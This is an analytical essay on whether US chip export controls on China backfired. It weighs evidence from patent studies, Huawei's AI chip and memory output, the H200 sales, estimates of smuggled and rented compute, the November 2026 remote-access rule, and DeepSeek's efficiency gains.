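A ban on exporting a product to China gives Chinese suppliers a protected market. When the United States lists a single firm, that firm's Chinese competitors can still import the product, so local suppliers gain fewer customers and have less reason to innovate. The competitors may also take over the listed firm's business, in which case its lost revenue and patents overstate the loss to China.

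The 2007 rule also left Chinese engineers free to work with Americans on other projects. If Cao and colleagues are right that American co-inventors are important, the Entity List did more damage to research than the 2007 rule because it broke up those partnerships.

Liu and colleagues follow firms for about six years after the rule, while the United States added many of the firms on the Entity List only after 2018. The later period also includes a trade war and the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed research at both listed and unlisted firms. A study that measures only the difference between the two groups would miss any shared effect.

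The studies conflict partly because they count different kinds of patents. Liu and colleagues include utility models, a Chinese form of patent for smaller improvements that receives much less examination. Cao and colleagues count only invention patents and adjust them for quality. A firm that makes many small changes to replace a foreign part may therefore look more innovative in the first study than in the second. This can't explain the whole difference, because Liu and colleagues also found an increase in invention patents granted by the Chinese patent office.

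Subsidies complicate every comparison. If the Chinese government subsidises a firm because the United States has listed it, the listing has provoked the spending. If the government would have paid anyway, researchers may attribute the effect of Chinese industrial policy to the American control. The 23 per cent rise in subsidies in the year of listing suggests that Beijing was responding. But Hayakawa and Yang also found a selection effect, in that firms already receiving larger subsidies were more likely to be listed.

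The studies agree most about suppliers. Liu and colleagues found more patents among Chinese firms that made the restricted goods, and Cao and colleagues found a small increase in upstream fields. In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a revised version of their study of American and Chinese supply chains, Crosignani, Han and colleagues found that restricted Chinese firms replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones. Together these results are good evidence that controls create demand for Chinese substitutes.

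The quality of the substitutes is harder to judge and probably depends on the product. American firms could sell the goods in Liu and colleagues' study to China without a licence until 2007. Advanced chips and the tools to make them are much harder to copy than those goods. The chip controls since October 2022 restrict sales to the whole country, as the 2007 rule did, so they may create at least as much demand for substitutes, but Chinese firms will find that demand harder to meet.

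### What patents leave out

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. The owner does not have to show that a factory can make the product cheaply, reliably or in large numbers, and that kind of production is the main difficulty with advanced chips.

A modern chip goes through roughly a thousand manufacturing steps, and a serious fault in any of them can ruin it. If each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the chips will work, but at 99.9 per cent only about 37 per cent will. A factory can therefore use the same designs and hold the same patents as its rival but produce far fewer working chips from the same materials.

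Much of the knowledge needed to close such a gap never appears in a patent. Engineers learn how to adjust each machine through long practice, and their employers usually keep the settings secret because a patent application would publish them. Firms that do military work or fear further American restrictions have more reason for secrecy. Patent counts may therefore miss some progress as well as exaggerate it.

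A Chinese company might patent a better transistor and still lack the lithography tool to print it. The quality, quantity and cost of the chips that Chinese factories produce are therefore better evidence of their ability than patents are. Liu and colleagues accept that their study leaves open whether the extra innovation led to lasting technological improvement. After the rule, the affected firms' sales were 3.4 per cent lower than those of comparison firms, and their capital was 5.7 per cent lower.

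### The Napoleonic blockade

Réka Juhász (2018), whose work Liu and colleagues cite, studied a historical parallel using evidence about production instead of patents. From 1806, Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of the European territories he controlled. Juhász examined how this affected cotton spinning in France, where mills had struggled to compete with yarn from Britain, the world leader in mechanised spinning.

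Smugglers kept bringing in British goods, but mostly through southern Europe, so northern France became better protected from British competition than the south. Juhász found that this temporary interruption of trade helped the better-protected regions build more mechanised spinning capacity. They still had more of it decades after the wars, and their industrial output per person remained higher until the second half of the nineteenth century.

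This is the best historical support for the claim that a cut-off can help a country catch up. But the blockade mainly kept out a finished product. Britain also banned the export of its spinning machines, but French workshops were already building copies. The closest modern equivalent would be a ban on finished chips in a world where China could make its own lithography machines. The comparison between regions is also not enough by itself to measure France's overall gain, since some mills that opened in the north might otherwise have opened in the south.

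### Costs to American suppliers

When the United States restricts exports to a Chinese firm, its American suppliers lose sales. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 per cent more than expected after the government announced the restriction. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion. These figures reflect investors' expectations, but the suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also later fell relative to similar firms, and banks lent to them on stricter terms. In the first three years, the suppliers did not make up for the loss with new customers in the United States or friendly countries.

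Controls on other countries have had similar effects. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a working paper published by the US Census Bureau, examines the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected American firms also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The share of American exports under some form of control doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more firms now face this risk.

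These losses could undermine the policy if they leave American firms with less money for research, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in suppliers' capital spending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined R&D spending, patents and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence of harm. But strong demand for AI chips elsewhere may have hidden the effect of losing Chinese customers. Cao and colleagues found that patenting declined among American firms that had worked with Chinese inventors, though not among American firms in general.

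Supporters of the controls argue that the United States can accept some losses if China loses more. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Crosignani's co-author Marco Macchiavelli, accepts that the controls reduce American profits but argues that the relative position of American and foreign firms matters more. On this view, the greater danger is that foreign competitors sell China what American firms are barred from selling.

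Crosignani and colleagues describe how restricted Chinese firms bought more lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML after the United States limited its exports of chip technology. The Dutch government restricted ASML's sales only several years later, under heavy American pressure. Until then, American suppliers bore the cost of the controls while Chinese chipmakers could still buy some of the equipment they needed.

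## China's effort to make its own AI chips

The Chinese state paid for chip factories as early as the 1990s, and its current drive for self-sufficiency began in 2014, before the broad American controls. Those controls therefore did not start the drive, but it is an open question how far American policy changed government spending, Chinese firms' purchases and the factories' performance.

### State money before the broad controls

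The national chip plan of June 2014 had economic and security motives. China was spending more on imported chips than on crude oil, and a year earlier Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had revealed how American agencies used American technology firms for spying. In September 2014 the government set up an investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. It has since raised money twice more.

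| Round | Date | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| First | September 2014 | 139 billion yuan |
| Second | October 2019 | 204 billion yuan |
| Third | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan |

The second round of funding came five months after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, and the third came after the export controls of 2022 and 2023. American pressure may have led to the increases in spending, but the dates alone don't prove it. The press was already reporting plans for a second round in March 2018, before any of the measures that alarmed Beijing most.

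In 2015 the government launched a wider industrial programme, Made in China 2025, which aimed for Chinese suppliers to meet 70 per cent of the country's demand for chips by 2025. CSIS puts public funding for chips since 2014 at about $150 billion, but Chinese suppliers met only about 30 per cent of demand. This was partly because Chinese firms generally preferred foreign chips, which were better, and Chinese factories preferred foreign tools. Before the controls tightened, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market.

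### The supercomputer refusal of 2015

One early American refusal to export chips looks like a clear case of backfire. In 2015 the world's fastest supercomputer was Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine with Intel processors. Its builders planned to roughly double its speed with newer Intel chips. The US government refused Intel a licence to supply them, and in February of that year it put three Chinese supercomputing centres and the university that built Tianhe-2 on the Entity List, saying they were believed to be involved in nuclear explosive activities.

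In June 2016 a new Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking. It used Chinese-designed processors and ran at 93 petaflops (93 thousand trillion calculations a second), nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2.

The refusal can't have started the TaihuLight project. Designing a processor and building a machine around it takes years, and TaihuLight appeared only about sixteen months after the refusal. A Chinese supercomputer had already used processors from the same family in 2011. The refusal may have added money or urgency to the work, but China would probably have built TaihuLight anyway.

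Tianhe-2 itself is better evidence of the refusal's effect. Its builders used their own accelerator instead of the Intel chips they had wanted. They had already presented the accelerator at a conference in July 2015, but the upgraded machine didn't enter the ranking until 2018, about two years later than planned. The refusal therefore delayed the upgrade and made the machine less dependent on Intel.

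Despite its headline speed, TaihuLight was slower than the older Tianhe-2 on a second benchmark, which depends more on moving data in and out of memory. Chinese engineers had matched the foreign product on one measure but remained behind on another, at a time when Chinese chipmakers could still buy most foreign tools.

### ZTE, Huawei and the rules of 2022

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms for seven years from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE stopped its main operations for lack of American parts. President Trump then agreed to lift the ban in return for a fine and new management, and ZTE reopened in July.

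The ban punished a specific offence and lasted only three months, but it showed Chinese leaders how quickly Washington could stop a large company from operating. In May 2018 Xi Jinping told a meeting of scientists that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. He had called foreign control of core technology China's greatest hidden danger two years earlier, so the ban reinforced an existing view.

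Huawei had prepared for the same treatment. When the United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019, the head of its chip-design unit told staff that the company would now use the backup chips, or "spare tyres", that it had developed over many years. A month before the listing, Huawei had set up a company to invest in Chinese chip suppliers. Some of what Huawei did after the listing therefore continued work it had already begun because it feared a cut-off, as in the earlier example where a state builds before anyone bans its imports.

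The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, made Huawei's first Ascend AI processors until the American rule of May 2020 forced it to stop. Huawei turned to SMIC, and in August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Huawei also used shell companies to trick TSMC into making about two million pieces of silicon for its AI processors.

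Since the October 2022 rules, which covered the whole country, the biggest change has been in what Chinese firms buy. CSIS reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, above the government's target of 30 per cent. Their share reached 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition equipment. American toolmakers, which have an interest in showing that the controls hurt their business, told CSIS that their sales in China would be growing much faster if customers were not deliberately replacing American equipment.

 

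Government orders also explain some of the shift. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. CSIS argues that decades of such pressure had failed to make Chinese buyers switch to domestic suppliers, and that the export controls succeeded because buyers now feared losing their foreign supply. This is plausible, though most of the gains in chipmaking tools were probably for older kinds of chip, which Chinese firms were learning to make more cheaply anyway.

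### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips are also less powerful, averaging about 0.6 H100-equivalents each, compared with about 3.9 for Nvidia's. Huawei's total output would therefore be 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6 per cent.

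These figures compare the chips' specifications. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its customers probably get less performance from each chip. Huawei compensates by linking many more chips into one system, and Epoch AI considers it most competitive in this area.

High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production most. Epoch AI works out the 2026 total from the memory available for each type of chip.

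| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of it before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the rest of that stock in 2026. Output in 2027 will be a better measure of what China can make without foreign memory.

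Even the estimate for Chinese high-bandwidth memory may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker yet produces this memory in volume, and that Huawei has not named the source of its own-brand memory. Rising prices also suggest a shortage. Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* reports that Huawei raised the reference price of its 950DT chip by 20 to 50 per cent in less than two months, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000).

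### Factories and lithography

SMIC makes the processor itself, and it has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. It ordered one from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew the export licence. SMIC instead prints fine patterns with deep ultraviolet machines by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use.

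Flaws are also more costly on a large chip. If a process leaves *D* flaws per square centimetre, the chance that a piece of silicon with area *A* has none is roughly

exp(−*DA*)

Huawei's 910C chip uses two pieces of silicon of about 6.65 square centimetres each, and the 950 uses two of about 4. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 flaws per square centimetre, 45 per cent of the smaller pieces would be flawless, compared with 26 per cent of the larger ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the pieces for this reason, although each smaller piece has less room for computing circuits.

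According to an essay published by Asia Society, SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent and has about a third of the yield. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC still aims to increase its advanced capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. Chips are cut from these silicon discs, and the number that work will also depend on the yield.

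Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company lacked the capacity to satisfy even its Chinese customers and had no plan for a full international launch of its AI chips (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

### A growing share at home and a small share of the world

Chinese chips have gained ground quickly in China. In 2025, Chinese makers had about 41 per cent of the country's AI accelerator market and Nvidia had 55 per cent, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* reports that Nvidia's share fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 per cent.

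Forecasts for the whole of 2026 vary widely. In December 2025, TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) projected that domestic chips would take about 50 per cent of China's high-end market and imports such as the H200 nearly 30 per cent. In August 2026, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) raised the domestic forecast to nearly 90 per cent. Few H200s had arrived by then, so part of the increase reflects the lack of imports. IDC's shares are lower partly because it counts all accelerators, including weaker Nvidia products.

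A rising share at home is compatible with a falling share of the world's computing power. If we ignore exports of Chinese chips, the two are related as follows:

Chinese chips' share of world compute = their share of the Chinese market × China's share of world purchases

The table gives an invented example in units of compute.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips bought in China | 3 | 4 |
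| Imported chips bought in China | 7 | 4 |
| World total | 100 | 200 |
| Chinese chips' share of the Chinese market | 30% | 50% |
| Chinese chips' share of world compute | 3% | 2% |

Chinese production grows by a third, but the world total doubles. The share of China's chips that are made at home rises mostly because imports fall. Something similar happened in the first half of 2026, when Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44 per cent. If they had stayed level and everything else had been the same, Huawei's share would have been about 23 per cent instead of 28.

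Chip counts also make Chinese producers look stronger than they are. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) estimates that Chinese firms will ship 2.1 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025, and take about 13 per cent of the world market. Their share of computing power will be smaller because their chips are less powerful.

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projected that Huawei would produce 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even if it made 800,000 chips in the first year, two million in the second and four million in the third. CFR called these assumptions very aggressive. Epoch AI's later estimate matches CFR's chip count for 2025 but is well below it for 2026.

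If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, so its lead in total compute would shrink only from about 200 times to 100 times.

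Huawei's outlook is better by other measures. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for some kinds of inference, its output would rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least thirteen times its 2026 output. Nvidia will probably have moved further ahead by then, but China would have far more home-made computing power than it has now.

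### The H200 sales

Nvidia has long argued that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers on American technology, and that refusing creates customers for Huawei. Washington partly accepted this argument in December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200. The H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China before. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped controlled access would slow China's push for independence.

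The United States let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China on restrictive terms. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, the chips had to be independently tested in the United States, and they faced a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

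Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips, but their government was less willing to let them buy them. ByteDance and Alibaba asked about large orders within days of Trump's announcement because no Chinese chip could match the H200 for training, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025). The government had already barred state-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips. Officials considered making firms buy a set ratio of domestic chips to H200s (Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025)), and in January customs officers initially blocked imports, according to TIME.

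Beijing later relaxed its position slightly. In August, Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Those 20,000 chips were about 5 per cent of the 400,000 or more that the two companies and Alibaba had been allowed to buy in January. China's planning agency had to approve each purchase and wanted most of the chips kept in Hong Kong, which lacks the data centres and power to run them.

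By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large firms had received about 10,000 each. Even if all ten licensed companies had received that many, the total would be only 100,000 of the 750,000 chips Washington had licensed. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China under these licences in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, however, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping the chips. She gave no reason, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

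The episode counts against the simple form of Nvidia's argument, because an American offer to sell did not restore China's dependence. The Chinese government could refuse on its firms' behalf. Officials reportedly told companies to use the H200 for training and to favour Chinese chips for inference. This policy allowed imports of chips that Chinese factories could not yet replace and protected the market for those they could.

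But the H200 offer came after years of restrictions, including the halt in H20 sales only months earlier, so Beijing had good reason to expect another cut-off. That means the H200 sales don't show what China would have done if the United States had never restricted chips. Beijing also worried that someone might tamper with the chips, because every one was inspected on American soil.

Chinese firms still buy Nvidia products when Washington and Beijing allow it. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion at list price. They still prefer Nvidia, which suggests that a reliable supply might have kept them dependent on it for longer if Beijing had let them choose.

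### Whether the controls backfired

The best argument that the controls backfired is that they gave Chinese chipmakers demanding customers. Before 2022 the chipmakers had state money but few such buyers. Now Chinese AI companies have to use Huawei's chips, find their faults and help to fix them. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to its V4 model, and that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. DeepSeek had earlier failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Epoch AI accepts that feedback from these companies could improve Huawei's software faster than its specifications suggest, but thinks this process has barely begun.

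Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said the controls had given Huawei a $50 billion market. He also told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. That is hard to reconcile with IDC's figure of 34 per cent unless he meant only Nvidia's more advanced chips. Nvidia stood to gain from looser rules. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who also works for a business consultancy, wants to lift the controls on memory and limit the rest to the most advanced products, according to the Asia Society essay, which opposes his position.

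The essay replies that China's drive to make its own chips began before the controls, and that the controls forced Chinese firms to use worse chips while AI was growing fastest. The think tank IFP adds that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States sells, and the H200 episode supports this. Some defenders of the controls also have a stake in them. Chris McGuire, for example, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House when it wrote them.

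Critics of the export controls therefore have good evidence on spending and the move away from American suppliers, while defenders have good evidence that Chinese factories make few chips, at high cost and with limited performance.

### Controls on chips and controls on tools

Consistent with the earlier worked example, most of the evidence that controls backfired in China comes from the bans on finished chips, while most of the evidence that they delayed it comes from the bans on chipmaking tools and memory. Triolo's proposal to free memory exports would therefore give Chinese firms less reason to make their own memory, but it would also remove the main limit on Huawei's output.

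Chipmaking tools are also easier to control than chips. CSIS, although critical of the controls, points out that manufacturers make few of these tools, which are hard to install and maintain, whereas factories make chips by the million and smugglers can hide them in ordinary shipments.

Controls on chipmaking tools can still provoke China to develop its own, as the growth of Chinese toolmakers shows. These companies have so far done best in etching, deposition and equipment for older chips, and worst in lithography. CSIS cites reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines to be ready for production until after 2030. ASML delivered its first test machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology in mass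 production only around 2019. Chinese engineers may need less time because they know the method works and have a machine to copy.

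## Chinese access to computing power and the standing of its AI models

Chinese factories can't yet make enough AI chips for the country's developers, who have also used legally imported chips, smuggled chips and chips rented in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips from all four sources through roughly the end of 2025 and estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent confidence that the true figure is between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

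| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

About 86 per cent of the compute China imported legally arrived after the October 2022 controls, in permitted chips such as the A800, H800 and H20. These chips supplied as much computing power as about 400,000 H100s, nearly as much as smuggled chips did. CNAS (2026) calculated that the January 2026 licensing policy would also allow up to 850,000 H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, but few H200s have entered mainland China.

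Huawei's chips account for more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese firms, and some of that compute may be foreign too. Huawei reportedly obtained two million pieces of silicon from TSMC by deception. That would be enough for a million of its 910C chips, and ChinaTalk counts only 650,000.

All these figures measure a chip's peak arithmetic speed. As in the earlier comparison with Nvidia, this measure probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. It also understates that of the H20, which has unusually fast memory and may be better than an H100 for inference.

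### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with court cases and press reports, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or left the legal supply chain. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that total.

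Some of those chips may never have reached China, while investigators probably missed many others. If 150,000 of the reported H100-equivalents arrived and investigators detect 10 per cent of all smuggling, the true total is 1.5 million. It falls to 600,000 if they detect 25 per cent, and to under 190,000 if they detect 80 per cent. Epoch AI considers all these rates plausible, which is the main reason its range is so wide. Its other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

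About half of the difference between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's median estimates comes from the number of chips, which Epoch AI puts at 466,000 and ChinaTalk at 378,000. The rest comes from the type of chip, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in more of Nvidia's newest chips in 2025. One of these, the B200, has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

Both estimates draw on an earlier model by CNAS, so they are not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Trade statistics provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The discrepancy is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show how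 many chips were involved.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, the Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the share at 22 per cent. The two figures can be reconciled, because Epoch AI leaves out chips rented abroad. Adding ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips to Epoch AI's total lowers the smuggled share to about 23 per cent.

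Estimates of the rented share range more widely, from IFP's 24 per cent to ChinaTalk's 36 per cent. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts it at about 30 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Data centres have not had to report who rents their chips, and the big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much they supply to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk therefore added up known projects and multiplied the result to allow for unknown ones.

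A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. It also arrived at about 2.8 million, but warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. If the figure is right, Chinese developers had access to about 14 per cent of the world's AI compute.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

ChinaTalk estimated that renting was the largest of the four sources. BIS (2026) restricted renting to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries.

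The rule took effect on 19 November. It applies above a threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can carry out about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its performance is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

and the threshold is equal to

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

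According to the National Law Review (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than the threshold amount of compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. Data centres that share work count as one.

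The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre that later starts to provide this much compute to a Chinese customer needs a licence. Some data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS will review applications case by case, so Chinese companies may keep some access. The rule exempts certain commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. It also separately requires licences for chips going to five more countries.

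### The first reported effects

Most of the early evidence comes from statements by the companies and from press reports with unnamed sources.

| Company | Reported effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | A future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop | Its president, on an earnings call |
| Alibaba | It could scale back its long-term target for data centres | Its chief executive |
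| Zhipu | Its GLM-5.5 model, due in November, could slip to early 2027 or later | An unnamed source |
| Moonshot | The time between major releases could double from six months to a year or more | An unnamed source |

The two reports on Zhipu and Moonshot come from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters article in The Business Times. Moonshot's estimate assumes it loses all access to compute abroad. The company has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia (The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026)).

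This evidence covers only a few weeks and consists mostly of forecasts. A company that was going to miss its targets anyway can blame the new rule. Zhipu's model was already running late, partly because American developers had made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

Banks and suppliers have already become more cautious. Five lenders discussed withdrawing from, or declining to join, a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance*. Some distributors have reportedly refused to sell chips to any company that rents compute to Chinese customers, even in amounts below the threshold. American suppliers were similarly cautious after earlier export controls.

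If the rule lasts, it may do more to limit future growth than to remove existing capacity. IFP had projected that the compute Chinese firms could use abroad would rise from about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The rule would also affect some companies more than others. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Before the rule, Moonshot was negotiating to rent clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The rule's threshold also applies in Europe.

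### A small gap in models and a large gap in compute

In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year. In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to a committee of Congress that China's best models were still behind by "several months or more", with the United States ahead in mathematics, reasoning, coding and long autonomous tasks. Later that year, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Tom's Hardware still put China's open-weight models months behind.

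These judgements are rough, because the size of the gap depends on the test and comparisons of released models leave out those that companies are still using only internally.

The gap in compute is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. One of China's largest data centres, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

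A sevenfold gap in compute can produce a gap of only months in models, because better methods keep reducing the amount of compute a given result requires. Suppose the requirement falls by two-thirds every year and Chinese developers triple their compute every year. If *t* is the number of years they need to match what American developers can do today, then

3^*t* × 3^*t* = 7

so *t* is about 0.9, or eleven months. If Chinese compute stopped growing, only better methods would help, and *t* would rise to about 1.8 years. These growth rates are illustrative, but they show why a rule that stops China from adding compute could matter more than the size of the gap on the day it takes effect.

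Benchmark scores also don't show some of the effects of a compute shortage, because running a test takes far less compute than serving millions of customers. RAND argues that the American advantage will matter most in how widely the economy can use AI. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In mid-November DeepSeek limited how long a document its chatbot would read, because it needed the compute for training, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times.

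### DeepSeek and the claim that scarcity forced efficiency

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that was comparable to OpenAI's o1 but needed much less compute. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, critics of the chip controls took this as evidence that a developer no longer needs huge numbers of advanced chips to compete. Some go further and argue that the controls helped Chinese engineers by forcing them to become more efficient.

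DeepSeek had advanced chips, however. It reported training V3, the model on which its rival to o1 was based, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, almost three times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The H800 met the October 2022 limits but did arithmetic roughly as fast as the H100, though it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A loosely drawn rule therefore did not stop a skilled company, but DeepSeek's success does not show that it could have managed without American chips. The cost DeepSeek published, about $5.6 million, covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

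Scarcity seems to have influenced what Chinese engineers worked on. Chan says they concentrate on efficiency more than their American rivals, largely out of necessity. Many Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which runs only part of the model for each piece of text. DeepSeek also developed a method that reduces the compute and memory a model needs to relate the words in a text to one another. But American companies also want cheaper models, and Google researchers published an influential version of mixture of experts in 2017, before any of the chip controls.

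Efficiency is also a poor substitute for chips in the long run, because competitors can copy it. Suppose one country has 1 unit of compute and another has 7. If the first finds a method that triples what each chip can do, its effective compute rises to 3. Once it publishes the method, the second country can use it too, which raises that country's effective compute to 21 and restores the seven-to-one ratio.

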